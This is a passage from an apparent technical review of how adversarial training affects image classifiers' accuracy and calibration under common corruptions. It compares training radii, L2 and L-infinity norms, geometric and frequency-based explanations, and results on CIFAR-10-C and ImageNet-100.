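| 8/255 | 83.6 | 75.5 | 8.2 | 79.3 | 77.5 | 81.8 | 73.2 |
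| 12/255 | 76.5 | 69.4 | 7.1 | 73.2 | 71.5 | 75.1 | 64.7 |

(The paper prints two conflicting sets of accuracies for the original test set. According to the set not used here, the 1/255 network would be more accurate on artificially brightened images than on the originals, which is implausible.)

The first row makes adversarial training look more helpful than it is. Sridhar and colleagues trained the standard network for only 50 passes through the data and the robust ones for 200, and their standard network is almost ten points less accurate on the original images than the standard ResNet-18 of Kireev and colleagues. Comparing the robust rows with one another is fairer, since they differ only in the radius and in the attack's step size, which is proportional to the radius.

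As the radius grows from 3/255 to 12/255, the loss shrinks by only 1.8 points while accuracy on the original images falls by 13.7. Adversarial training therefore provides almost all of its protection against these corruptions by a radius of 2/255 or 3/255, and a larger radius mainly makes the network less accurate in general. On the usual 15 corruptions, the 8/255 network averages 74.5%, almost the same as the well-trained standard network of Kireev and colleagues. A WideResNet-28-10 shows the same pattern, with 84.0% at 2/255, 76.7% at 8/255 and 68.5% at 12/255.

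Sridhar and colleagues offer a different explanation. Many networks contain units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, so a disturbance has a large effect when it pushes a value across zero. In their networks, the values entering the last such units are further from zero, on average, after training at a small radius. This may contribute, but they show only a correlation. The decline at large radii also doesn't seem to need this explanation, because networks trained at those radii lose slightly fewer points to corruption and are less accurate even without it.

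Another way to preserve accuracy on the original images is to leave some training images unaltered. Kireev and colleagues tried attacking only a quarter, half or three quarters of the images and found no benefit over attacking all of them at a well-chosen radius.

The training radius that works best against corruptions gives little protection against the usual attacks. Under an attack of radius 8/255, Sridhar and colleagues' network trained at 2/255 is 19.4% accurate, compared with 48.8% for their network trained at 8/255. To defend against attacks, they recommend training at a larger radius than the attack is expected to have. Among their ResNet-18s, the one trained at 8/255 was the best against an attack of radius 4/255.

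### Which corruptions account for the gain

Kireev and colleagues report how accurate their L2 network, trained at the best radius of 0.1, is on each corruption. These are the averages for the usual four groups of corruptions.

| Group | Standard (%) | L2, radius 0.1 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 52.9 | 81.6 | +28.8 |
| Blur | 74.8 | 83.2 | +8.4 |
| Digital | 79.2 | 82.6 | +3.4 |
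| Weather | 86.3 | 85.8 | −0.6 |

(Changes calculated before rounding.)

About two thirds of the total gain comes from noise, which accounts for three of the 15 corruptions. On the other twelve, the average rises by 3.7 points, from 80.1% to 83.8%. More than half of the blur gain comes from frosted glass. In this grouping, weather results get slightly worse, because a large drop on fog outweighs the gains on snow and frost. Kireev and colleagues, however, write that L2 training helps with every type of corruption. In the digital group, results on contrast also get worse.

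Adversarial training helps more as corruptions become more severe. L-infinity training at 1/255 adds 3.2 percentage points of accuracy at the mildest level and 13.3 at the most severe, where accuracy rises from 57.9% to 71.2%. The standard network already classifies 87.6% of images correctly at the mildest level, so there is less room for improvement.

The best training radius differs by corruption. In Sridhar and colleagues' sweep, accuracy peaks at a radius of 1/255 for frost, 2/255 for JPEG compression, 3/255 for Gaussian noise and 4/255 for frosted glass. The best radius varies even more in Kireev and colleagues' L2 results, where it is about ten times as large for impulse noise as for frost. The radius that gives the highest average accuracy therefore depends on the mix of corruptions in the benchmark, and someone who expects mostly noisy images should choose a larger radius than someone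 who expects frost.

Even for Gaussian noise, accuracy declines once the radius passes 3/255, because the network gets worse at classifying images without noise. At 12/255 it misclassifies almost a quarter of them. Adding noise lowers accuracy by less as the radius grows: 11.7 points at 1/255, 4.3 at 8/255 and 3.3 at 12/255.

### Did the choice of radius inflate the results?

Kireev and colleagues chose each radius by its accuracy on the same 15 corruptions they used to report results. Choosing the best of several results can make a method look better than it is, so they repeated the selection on the four extra corruptions: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation. This gave the same radii on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-100, the subset described below, it gave a different L-infinity radius but the same test accuracy of 47.7%.

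The check makes it unlikely that a lucky choice of radius produced the CIFAR-10 gain. The nearly flat L2 curve around its peak also supports this. However, the extra corruptions resemble the test corruptions. Speckle noise and Gaussian blur are similar to the noises and blurs on which adversarial training does best, so the check cannot show that the same radius would suit very different corruptions.

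### Confidence on corrupted images

A classifier that is often wrong is less dangerous if its confidence drops accordingly. The expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Kireev and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered this error on CIFAR-10-C from 16.6% for the standard network to 10.8% for the L-infinity network at 1/255 and 10.5% for the L2 network. On the original images, it raised the error slightly, from 2.9% to 3.9% and 3.7%, respectively.

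The L-infinity network's lower calibration error on corrupted images probably comes from its higher accuracy (82.7%, against 74.6% for the standard network) and not from lower confidence. If both networks are overconfident at every level of confidence, their calibration error equals their average confidence minus their accuracy. Average confidence would then be about 91.2% for the standard network (74.6 + 16.6) and 93.5% for the L-infinity network (82.7 + 10.8).

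Temperature rescaling is a simple correction that divides a network's outputs by a constant. Kireev and colleagues chose the constant on uncorrupted images and applied it to the corrupted ones. This lowered the calibration error to 11.3% for the standard network and 5.8% for the robust L2 network, which remained better calibrated.

Calibration error does not show which radius is best, because it keeps falling as the radius grows, even where accuracy also falls. A useless classifier that gave each of the ten classes a probability of 10% would have no calibration error, because it would be right 10% of the time.

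### ImageNet and larger models

Kireev and colleagues repeated the experiment on ImageNet-100 because searching for the best radius on the full ImageNet would have taken too much computation. ImageNet-100 consists of every tenth ImageNet class, with images at 224 by 224 pixels.

| Training of ResNet-18 | Original images (%) | Corrupted images (%) | Calibration error under corruption (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
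| Standard | 86.6 | 47.5 | 10.0 |
| L-infinity, best radius | 86.5 | 47.7 | 12.4 |
| L2, best radius | 86.3 | 48.4 | 9.4 |

Adversarial training gains 0.2 points with L-infinity perturbations and 0.9 with L2, compared with 8.1 and 8.8 on CIFAR-10-C. Kireev and colleagues did not repeat these training runs from different random starting points, but they did for a related method on CIFAR-10, where accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The L-infinity gain is no larger than that and is the best of eight radii, so it is not evidence of any benefit. The L2 gain may be real but has little practical value. AugMix reaches 52.3% with the same network.

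The effect of adversarial training varies slightly with the severity of the corruption, which the averages don't show. Both robust networks do slightly worse than the standard one at the two mildest levels and slightly better at the two most severe, where L2 training adds 1.8 and 2.5 points. The calibration benefit is also doubtful. L-infinity training increases calibration error, and after temperature rescaling the L2 network's error is 6.5%, compared with 6.4% for the standard network.

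This partly settles the dispute. Rusak and colleagues were right that robust ImageNet models, as published, do worse on corrupted images. Training with a smaller radius avoids the loss of accuracy on ImageNet-100, but the gain is much smaller than on CIFAR-10. The reason is unclear because the two experiments differ in image size, number of classes and the difficulty of the corruptions.

There is less evidence for larger and newer models. Wang and colleagues trained their robust vision transformers only at 8/255, a radius at which ResNet-18 does not gain either. Their standard ImageNet-pretrained transformer already does better on CIFAR-10-C than the best L2 versions of ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28-10. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) cites findings that fine-tuning a model pretrained on a large dataset can make it substantially more robust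 to shifts than training from scratch. Small-radius training might add less to such a model, which has fewer errors left to correct, but testing this would require a sweep like that of Kireev and colleagues on a pretrained transformer.

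## Why does adversarial training help with noise and blur but not with fog and contrast?

Adversarial training prepares a network for changes that people can hardly see, but it helps most under heavy noise, where it raised accuracy by almost 29 points in a test by Kireev and colleagues. It lowers accuracy on fog and contrast. Ford and colleagues explain the gain on noise with a geometric argument that does not cover the other corruptions. Later work has looked for an explanation of the difference in how coarse or fine each corruption is.

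### The distance to the nearest error

Adding Gaussian noise to a correctly classified image $x_0$ changes each of its $n$ values by an independent random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. The squared length of the noise is a sum of $n$ terms that average $\sigma^2$, so when $n$ is large the length is almost always close to $\sigma\sqrt n$. The noisy copies therefore lie near a sphere of that radius around $x_0$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at $\sigma=0.1$ a typical noisy copy is 5.54 from $x_0$.

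Now suppose that the network is linear, which means that a flat boundary separates the images it gets right from those it gets wrong. Let $d$ be the distance from $x_0$ to the boundary. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error, and that part has standard deviation $\sigma$ however many dimensions there are. The error rate in noise is then $\mu=\Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, and so

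$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

For an error rate of 1% at $\sigma=0.1$, this gives $d=0.1\times 2.33\approx 0.23$. Random noise of length 5.54 causes an error only 1 time in 100, but an adversarial change of length 0.23 in the right direction succeeds. In three dimensions, the noise would have a length of about 0.17, shorter than the adversarial change. In high dimensions, the noise can be much longer and still rarely cause an error because its length is spread over thousands of directions, nearly all parallel to the boundary.

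At a fixed error rate, the distance $d$ to the decision boundary is proportional to the noise's standard deviation $\sigma$, so a network that doubles its distance can tolerate twice as much noise. On CIFAR-10, an extra distance of 0.1 lets a linear network withstand a noise vector whose length is greater by about 2.4 at the same 1% error rate, so training against invisible changes can help with visible noise.

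### What holds for every classifier

Real networks are not linear. For noisy images, however, Ford and colleagues use a theorem that holds for any classifier, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Let $E$ be the set of images that the classifier gets wrong, and let $\mu$, the share of noisy copies that fall in $E$, be below one half. For a random noisy copy $x$ and any distance $\varepsilon$,

$$P\big[d(x,E)\le\varepsilon\big]\;\ge\;\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\varepsilon/\sigma\big)$$

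where $d(x,E)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest error. Setting $\varepsilon=-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ makes the right-hand side $\Phi(0)=\tfrac12$. At least half of the noisy copies therefore lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error, the same expression as in the linear case. For a given error rate, a flat boundary keeps the noisy copies as far from errors as possible.

If a classifier errs on 1% of the noisy copies of an image at $\sigma=0.1$, at least half of the copies are within 0.23 of an error, and 99.6% are within 0.5, the usual L2 radius. An attacker could therefore fool the classifier on almost all of them, ignoring the rule that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. To keep half of the copies safe at that radius, the classifier would have to err on fewer than about three noisy copies in ten million.

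The theorem does not prove the same for the original image, which is at the centre of the sphere rather than near its surface. A classifier could err on exactly those images that are more than 5.71 from $x_0$. It would get about 1% of the noisy copies wrong, and a typical copy would be only 0.17 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the original would be 5.71 from the nearest error. Concluding that clean images have errors close by requires evidence that the boundary is roughly flat.

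The theorem guarantees that a model that often errs in noise has errors close to the noisy images, but a model that rarely errs in noise can have them too. The theorem also covers only Gaussian noise, so it does not apply to blur, fog or contrast.

### How closely real networks fit

To test the linear formula, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network's error rate on each test image was 1%, then used projected gradient descent to search for the error nearest to that image. For standard, noise-trained and adversarially trained networks, most images lay close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained network departed from it most, with boundaries farther away than the formula predicted from its errors in noise.

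Error rates in noise predict the distance to the nearest error less well for individual images. In one ImageNet example, the network misclassified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda as a miniature poodle, which implies that the nearest "poodle" is at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any class found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance estimated from the noise errors.

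*Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), similarly reports that the loss around a typical image has almost no curvature in most random directions but curves strongly in a few, which tend to be the directions that attacks exploit. It also reports that adversarial training reduces this curvature and moves the decision boundary away from the images.

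The MNIST network that rounds pixels to black or white is an exception, but it is consistent with the argument because rounding makes the decision boundary far from flat. When random pixels turn black, its accuracy is 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for a standard network.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, later compared attacks and random changes directly. They trained small networks to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and found a successful attack on about 90% of the test images. They tried 2,000 random changes on each of these images. At least one change caused an error on only 2.6% of the images when the changes could be up to five times as long as the attack, and on 41% when they could be up to ten times as long. With the ten-times limit, a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where images have far more dimensions, failed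 on only 2.5%.

The networks are thus much less sensitive to random changes than to attacks, as the geometry implies, but they fail more often than they would with a single flat boundary. If the boundary were flat and as far away as the attack found, random changes of up to ten times that distance would fool the CIFAR-10 networks on about three images in 100,000. But if the true boundary were half as far away, they would fool the networks on nearly every image. The difference could therefore arise because the attacks miss the nearest error.

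### Training on noise or against attacks

Training on noise takes less computation than adversarial training, but results are mixed on how well it defends against attack, even though errors in noise and adversarial examples are closely related. Ford and colleagues found that it made networks moderately more resistant, but less than adversarial training did. Sutton and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 it did not significantly reduce vulnerability, even with large noise, and that it greatly lowered accuracy. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) reports that noise training was an excellent defence in an idealized task, but that it gets harder as the number of dimensions grows.

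The formula suggests why. At $\sigma=0.1$, a linear network that withstands every L2 change of length 0.5 misclassifies about three in ten million noisy copies. Noise training would rarely encounter these errors, whereas an attack searches for them directly. In practice, noise training leaves far more errors than that. When Ford and colleagues trained a network on noise with $\sigma=0.15$, it classified 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of the noisy test images.

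For common corruptions, the comparison is closer. Kireev and colleagues point to the difference between what the two methods minimize. In high dimensions, noise training in effect minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\|\rho\|_2=\sigma\sqrt n}\big[L(\theta,x+\rho,y)\big]$$

This is the average loss on the surface of one sphere, and it does not constrain the loss inside. Adversarial training instead lowers the maximum loss over the whole ball, including the centre, where the unaltered image is.

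A network trained only on images with noise of $\sigma=0.05$ had its lowest loss on test images with almost exactly that much noise, and its loss rose when there was more noise or less. The network had fitted to the amount of noise as well as the type. The L2 adversarially trained network showed no such dip in loss.

A simple remedy is to add noise to only half of the images in each batch. This scheme scores 85.0% on CIFAR-10-C and 93.2% on the original images, while adding noise to every image scores 80.5% and 92.5%. The amount of noise also differs, because each scheme uses the level that works best for it. L2 adversarial training scores 83.4% on CIFAR-10-C, which is better than adding noise to every image but worse than adding it to half.

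These totals favour noise training because they include noise corruptions, which resemble its training images. On the twelve other corruptions, L2 adversarial training and half-noise training tie at just under 84%. Training with noise on every image scores 79.4%, slightly below the standard network's 80.1%. On ImageNet-100, half-noise training scores 55.2% on all 15 corruptions, well ahead of adversarial training's 48.4%, although it lowers accuracy on the original images by almost three points. Adversarial training has the advantage of needing no knowledge of the corruptions, but it is not generally the better method.

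For very small changes, noise training and adversarial training both amount to penalizing steep gradients of the loss, so Kireev and colleagues tried that penalty on its own. It raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 74.6% to only about 78%, so it explains at most a good part of the gain.

### Corruptions far larger than the training radius

The best L2 training radius for CIFAR-10-C is 0.1. Kireev and colleagues describe the corruptions as an order of magnitude larger, and at the middle severity their L2 length averages about 5, fifty times the radius. The lengths range from 0.43 for the mildest defocus blur to 12.95 for the most severe brightening.

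Geometry explains most of why adversarial training helps with noise. In high dimensions, a small increase in an image's distance from the decision boundary lets the model tolerate much larger random changes. Kireev and colleagues suggest that something similar happens with other corruptions, but they note that these are more varied than the noise in Ford and colleagues' argument. Fog, for example, pushes every image towards pale, smooth grey rather than in a random direction, so high dimensions don't protect the model if a boundary lies that way.

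Size alone also doesn't predict how much a corruption lowers accuracy, so the kind of change it makes to the image must matter too. Fog and brightening are among the largest corruptions and are similar in size, but after L2 adversarial training at radius 0.1, accuracy is 77.5% in fog and 92.0% under brightening.

### Low and high spatial frequencies

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, sort corruptions by spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of striped wave patterns. Patterns with a few broad stripes across the picture are low frequencies, which carry overall shading and large shapes. Patterns with narrow stripes, down to one pixel wide, are high frequencies, which carry fine texture, grain and sharp edges. The Fourier transform computes how strongly each pattern is present.

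Natural images consist mostly of low frequencies. Gaussian noise contains all frequencies equally, so it has a larger share of high frequencies than a natural image does. Blur mainly removes high frequencies, while fog and reduced contrast mostly change low ones.

Yin and colleagues measure a network's sensitivity to each frequency by adding one wave pattern at a time, with an L2 norm of 4, to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and recording the error rate for each pattern. The standard network is highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and noise training both make it far less sensitive to high frequencies, but slightly more sensitive to the lowest. With random noise that contains only the very lowest frequencies, the standard network makes fewer than half as many errors as either the adversarially trained or the noise-trained network.

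They argue that both kinds of training make a network ignore fine detail, which noise and attacks easily disturb, and rely on coarse structure. This reduces the harm from noise and blur, which spoil fine detail, but increases the harm from fog and low contrast, which spoil coarse structure.

In a further experiment, Yin and colleagues tested this without any attacks or noise in training. They used a filter to remove either the high or the low frequencies from a network's input during both training and testing. The table gives accuracies in percent. The adversarially trained network is again the one Mądry and colleagues released.

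| Test images | Standard | Adversarial training | Noise training | High frequencies removed | Low frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.3 | 87.3 | 93.7 | 92.4 | 93.8 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 82.8 | 92.3 | 74.5 | 53.7 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 82.1 | 79.1 | 89.3 | 64.5 |
| Frosted glass | 56.8 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 47.4 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 87.1 | 92.4 | 90.0 | 92.8 |
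| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 81.9 | 88.1 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 | 57.0 | 69.2 | 78.1 |

Removing high frequencies, like adversarial training, raises accuracy on noise and blur and lowers it on fog and contrast. This is good evidence for the frequency explanation, since the filter changes only which frequencies the network can use. Removing low frequencies lowers accuracy by about 14 points on shot noise but only two on fog. On ImageNet, it even raises accuracy from 57.2% to 64.6% on fog and from 44.5% to 49.1% on low-contrast images.

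Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, later found the same trade-off with a different method. They penalized abrupt changes between neighbouring values in a network's first-layer output, which smooths out fine detail. On ImageNet-100, accuracy improved on all the high-frequency corruptions and fell on brightness, contrast and fog. The error rate on undamaged images rose from 11.8% to 14.8%.

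A filter that removes high frequencies is not necessarily a substitute for adversarial training. Attacks on a standard network contain more high frequencies than natural images do, but the network also makes errors that attacks can exploit at almost every other frequency. Yin and colleagues give this as the reason why defences such as JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, do not stop attacks. After adversarial training, the successful attacks shift towards low frequencies and have a spectrum like that of natural images.

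### The losses on fog and contrast

Ford and colleagues' results by severity show how large the losses can be. For the noise-trained network in the table, the amount of noise varied randomly during training, up to $\sigma=0.1$.

| Corruption and severity | Standard (%) | Adversarial training (%) | Noise training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast, mildest | 94.7 | 86.7 | 90.5 |
| Contrast, middle | 93.7 | 82.1 | 63.7 |
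| Contrast, most severe | 85.7 | 55.3 | 19.4 |
| Fog, mildest | 94.9 | 86.8 | 91.5 |
| Fog, middle | 94.0 | 79.2 | 77.9 |
| Fog, most severe | 76.6 | 44.2 | 38.0 |

At the mildest contrast level, the adversarially trained network is about eight points less accurate than the standard network, roughly the same gap as on uncorrupted images. At the most severe level, the gap grows to 30 points (55.29% versus 85.66%), so most of it comes from the corruption. Noise training lowers accuracy even more at that level.

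Adversarial training consistently lowers accuracy on fog across studies. In *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers* (2022), fog has the largest share of low frequencies of any corruption. In the paper's CIFAR-100 tests, a standard network scores 58.6% on fog, and one trained against projected gradient descent attacks scores 26.7%.

The loss on contrast depends more on which standard network is used for comparison. Ford and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both use a WideResNet-28-10, but averaged over severities, the first scores 92.2% on low-contrast images and the second only 82.3%. The adversarially trained network is the same in both studies and scores 77.0%. It trails by 15 points in Ford and colleagues' study and by five in Yin and colleagues', where it is already nine points behind on undamaged images.

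A smaller training radius reduces these losses but does not eliminate them. In Kireev and colleagues' sweep, accuracy in fog falls from 88.5% without adversarial training to 86.7% at an L2 radius of 0.01, 77.5% at 0.1 and 54.1% at 1. Accuracy on contrast falls from 76.4% to 72.3%, 63.5% and 44.0% at the same radii. Every radius they tried lowered accuracy on both corruptions, including radii that raised it on noise and most kinds of blur.

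### Where the frequency account falls short

Fog seems to do more than low-frequency damage, because training on noise with the same frequencies didn't help. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise that matched fog's average strength at every frequency. The network became less sensitive to low-frequency patterns, but its accuracy on foggy images fell at every severity, from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the most severe.

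They suggest that low frequencies are harder to ignore because they carry so much of the information in natural images. Another likely reason is that a spectrum records how strong each wave pattern is but not how the patterns line up. For example, fog forms a pale haze, while noise with the same spectrum forms random dark and light blotches.

Saikia and colleagues had more success with a different low-frequency change. They fine-tuned a network on images with altered contrast, which improved its accuracy on fog, frost, brightness and some kinds of noise, with no loss on undamaged images, but made it worse on blur. AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, helps more broadly. When Yin and colleagues trained a network with AutoAugment but left out the brightness and contrast operations, it scored 94.6% on fog, 95.3% on contrast and 78.3% on shot noise, all better than the standard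 network. So although adversarial training makes a network worse on fog, other training methods can make it more tolerant of noise without doing so.

Brightness fits this account less well. Its share of low frequencies is almost as high as contrast's, and at the highest severity it changes images more than any other corruption. Yet the adversarially trained network is only 0.2 points less accurate on brightened images than on the originals, while fog lowers its accuracy by 14.6 points.

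A possible explanation is that fog and low contrast shrink the differences between pixels, while brightening mostly leaves them intact. A network that has learned to ignore changes up to a certain size may also ignore the differences between a cat and a dog once those are small enough. This would also fit the steady decline as the training radius grows, but none of these studies tests it.

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, question the broader claim that networks generalize better if they depend less on high frequencies, as human vision does. They compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training, and measured how much accuracy each kept when a filter removed the high or low frequencies. Neither measure predicted performance across all their tests, and the correlations among adversarially trained networks often differed from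 those among the rest. To their surprise, networks that kept more accuracy on high frequencies alone tended to generalize better. Their results are averaged over many corruptions, so they do not contradict the trade-off between noise and fog, but they are evidence against the idea that relying on low frequencies makes networks more robust in general.

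## Why do models trained in the L2 norm do better on corruptions?

Fog lowers the accuracy of adversarially trained networks whichever norm limits the attack. But the norm seems to matter a great deal for average accuracy over all corruptions. In the three pairs of published models that share a recipe and a network, the L2 version leads the L-infinity version by 5.4 to 8.5 points on CIFAR-10-C. The L2 version also leads in a 2023 recipe that Li and colleagues list in both norms with the same large network, scoring 80.0% on their mixture of corruptions and new images, against 76.0% for the L-infinity version.

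All these models use the usual radius for their norm, which is 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2. Researchers did not choose these radii to make the two norms equally strict, so a fair comparison needs the best radius for each norm.

### How large is the advantage?

Kireev and colleagues searched for that radius in both norms. The first row below shows their ResNet-18 trained at the usual radii, and the other rows show networks trained at the radii that work best on corruptions.

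| Network and test | L-infinity (%) | L2 (%) | L2 lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10-C, usual radii | 73.8 | 79.4 | 5.6 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10-C | 82.7 | 83.4 | 0.7 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10-C | 84.8 | 85.5 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-18 with AugMix, CIFAR-10-C | 87.8 | 88.3 | 0.5 |
| ResNet-18 with AugMix and consistency penalty, CIFAR-10-C | 89.0 | 89.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-18, corrupted ImageNet-100 | 47.7 | 48.4 | 0.7 |

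(The consistency penalty discourages different outputs for altered copies of the same image.)

Choosing the radius well removes about seven eighths of the L2 lead on ResNet-18. The rest may be smaller than it appears in the table. On the four extra CIFAR-10 corruptions, which were not used to choose the radii, L2 training leads by only 0.3 points. The paper's L2 accuracies by severity for ImageNet-100 average 48.2%, not 48.4%, which would cut the lead there to 0.5 points.

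L2 training's lead of 0.7 points could be due to chance, because Kireev and colleagues did not repeat the L2 and L-infinity runs. They did run a related method three times, and its results had a standard deviation of 0.2 points. If L2 and L-infinity training vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $0.2\sqrt2\approx0.28$ points, and the lead is 2.5 times that. Allowing for the uncertainty of an estimate from only three runs, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in eight. But L2 training leads in four of the five tuned comparisons and ties in the fifth, so it probably has a small real advantage.

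The search for the best radius may have slightly favoured L2 on CIFAR-10. Kireev and colleagues tried 0.08 and 0.15 as well as the best L2 radius, 0.1, but the closest values they tried to the best L-infinity radius, 1/255, were half and twice as large. A finer search might find a better L-infinity radius. On ImageNet-100 the imbalance was reversed, with eight L-infinity radii and four L2 radii.

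### Unequal radii

For a change $\delta$ to an image with $n$ values, the two norms satisfy

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\;\le\;\|\delta\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt n\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

The left inequality holds with equality when only one value changes, and the right one does when every value changes by the same amount. For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt n=\sqrt{3072}\approx55.4$, so an L-infinity radius of 8/255 allows an L2 length of up to 1.74.

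Equal length does not mean equal strength, because an L2 attacker with a limit of 1.74 can make every change that the L-infinity attacker can, and many others. Another way to match the radii is to ask how much damage each attacker can do. Close to an image, the loss is roughly linear in the pixel values, with gradient $g$. The worst L2 change then raises the loss by $\varepsilon_2\|g\|_2$ and the worst L-infinity change by $\varepsilon_\infty\|g\|_1$, where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. The two are equal when

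$$\varepsilon_2=\varepsilon_\infty\,\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}$$

If the entries of $g$ follow a bell curve around zero, the ratio is about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}\approx44.2$. It is lower if a few pixels dominate the gradient.

| L-infinity radius | Greatest L2 length | L2 radius of equal strength (bell-curve gradient) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 1/255 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 1.39 |

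The usual L-infinity radius is about three times as large as the usual L2 radius of 0.5 under either conversion. Both are larger than is best for corruptions, so the L-infinity radius hurts performance on them more.

The sweeps by Kireev and colleagues allow a comparison at nearly equal length. Their single-step L-infinity attack moves almost every pixel value by the full radius, so at 1/255 the training changes have an L2 length of about 0.22. That network scores 82.7%, and the L2 network trained at 0.2 scores 82.9%. At half that length the L2 lead is larger. L2 training at 0.1 gives 83.4%, while L-infinity training at 0.5/255 gives at most 82.7%. At large radii the order may reverse. L2 training at a radius of 1 gives 73.7%, about the same as L-infinity training at 8/255, although the L-infinity changes can be 1.7 times as long.

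The sweeps therefore suggest that the large published gap comes mainly from unequal radii, but L2 training may still have a lead of a few tenths of a point near the best radii.

A badly matched pair of radii could also make L-infinity training look better. In *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021) report CIFAR-10-C accuracy of 73.8% for an L-infinity ResNet-34, 71.0% for an L2 one and 57.8% for a standard one. On the original images, the L2 network was as accurate as the standard one (94.9% and 94.8%), while the L-infinity network lost 1.3 points, which suggests that the L2 attack was milder. Yi and colleagues also prove that robustness to changes within a given radius limits the harm from shifts up to half that radius. Most corruptions in CIFAR-10-C are far larger than any radius in use, so the theorem does not establish which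 norm is better here.

### Clean accuracy

At the usual radii, L2 training lowers accuracy on the original images less than L-infinity training does, so an L2 model would be more accurate on corrupted images even if corruption lowered both models' accuracy by the same number of points. The best L2 model that Croce and colleagues list is even more accurate on the original images than their standard model, but it had extra training images and the standard model did not. Without extra images, the L2 version of the Gowal recipe is 5.6 points more accurate than the L-infinity version but less accurate than the standard model, so L2 training at a radius of 0.5 probably still lowers accuracy.

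Models with equal clean accuracy offer a test of this explanation. The pairs below come from the tables of Li and colleagues.

| Original test set, L-infinity / L2 (%) | Under shift, L-infinity (%) | Under shift, L2 (%) | L2 lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95.2 / 95.2 | 79.1 | 79.3 | 0.2 |
| 92.2 / 92.2 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 1.5 |
| 91.1 / 91.1 | 73.2 | 74.2 | 1.0 |
| 88.5 / 88.5 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 0.6 |

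(Leads calculated before rounding.)

A lead remains, but it is much smaller than the four points between the two versions of the 2023 recipe. Corruptions make up only half of the shifted score, and the lead can be larger on them alone. The L-infinity Gowal model with extra images and the L2 one without them have nearly equal clean accuracy, 91.1% and 90.9%, but the L2 model scores 84.9% on CIFAR-10-C and the L-infinity model 81.8%. They score about the same on new photographs, so the L2 model's lead comes entirely from corruptions.

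These pairs differ in training data and often in design. In the first pair, the L-infinity entry combines a robust network with a more accurate one. Clean accuracy therefore explains much of the published gap, though no controlled experiment has measured how much. This explanation overlaps with the first, because a stricter radius is one cause of lower clean accuracy.

At the tuned radii, the difference in accuracy on the original images explains less of the L2 network's lead under corruption. On CIFAR-10, the L2 network of Kireev and colleagues is 0.3 points more accurate on the original images, which accounts for just under half of its lead. On ImageNet-100, their L2 network is 0.2 points less accurate on the original images but still more accurate on the corrupted ones.

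### Geometry

Gaussian noise and an L2 limit are both the same in every direction. For a linear network, the error rate in Gaussian noise depends only on the L2 distance to the decision boundary. L2 training increases that distance directly. L-infinity training instead increases the L-infinity distance, which may correspond to a much shorter L2 distance than the conversion above suggests.

Two linear networks that both withstand L-infinity changes of up to exactly 1/255 can have very different error rates under noise. If a network uses only a single pixel value, its L2 distance to the boundary is also 1/255, and it errs on 48% of the noisy copies of an image when the noise has $\sigma=0.1$. If it gives all 3,072 values equal weight, its L2 distance is 0.22, and it errs on 1.5%.

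Real networks are more like the second. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (2018) proves that a linear classifier with random weights tolerates random noise about $\sqrt n$ times as large as the distance to its decision boundary, whether the noise is uniform or Gaussian. When the weights are spread out in this way, training in either norm should help against noise, so the better guarantee that the geometry gives L2 training does not necessarily lead to better results.

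A related argument concerns frequencies. By Parseval's theorem, the L2 length of a change is the same whether one adds up its pixel values or its wave patterns:

$$\sum_i\delta_i^2=\sum_k|\hat\delta_k|^2$$

Here $\hat\delta_k$ is the strength of wave pattern $k$, suitably scaled. An L2 limit thus allows the same length at every frequency, while under an L-infinity limit the allowed length varies modestly. A smooth wave that peaks at $\varepsilon$ has length $\varepsilon\sqrt{n/2}$. A checkerboard, the finest possible pattern, and a uniform brightening, the coarsest, both reach $\varepsilon\sqrt n$, so the L-infinity limit has no simple bias towards fine or coarse patterns. It is far stricter than the L2 limit on changes concentrated in a few pixels, which L2 training allows the attacker to use.

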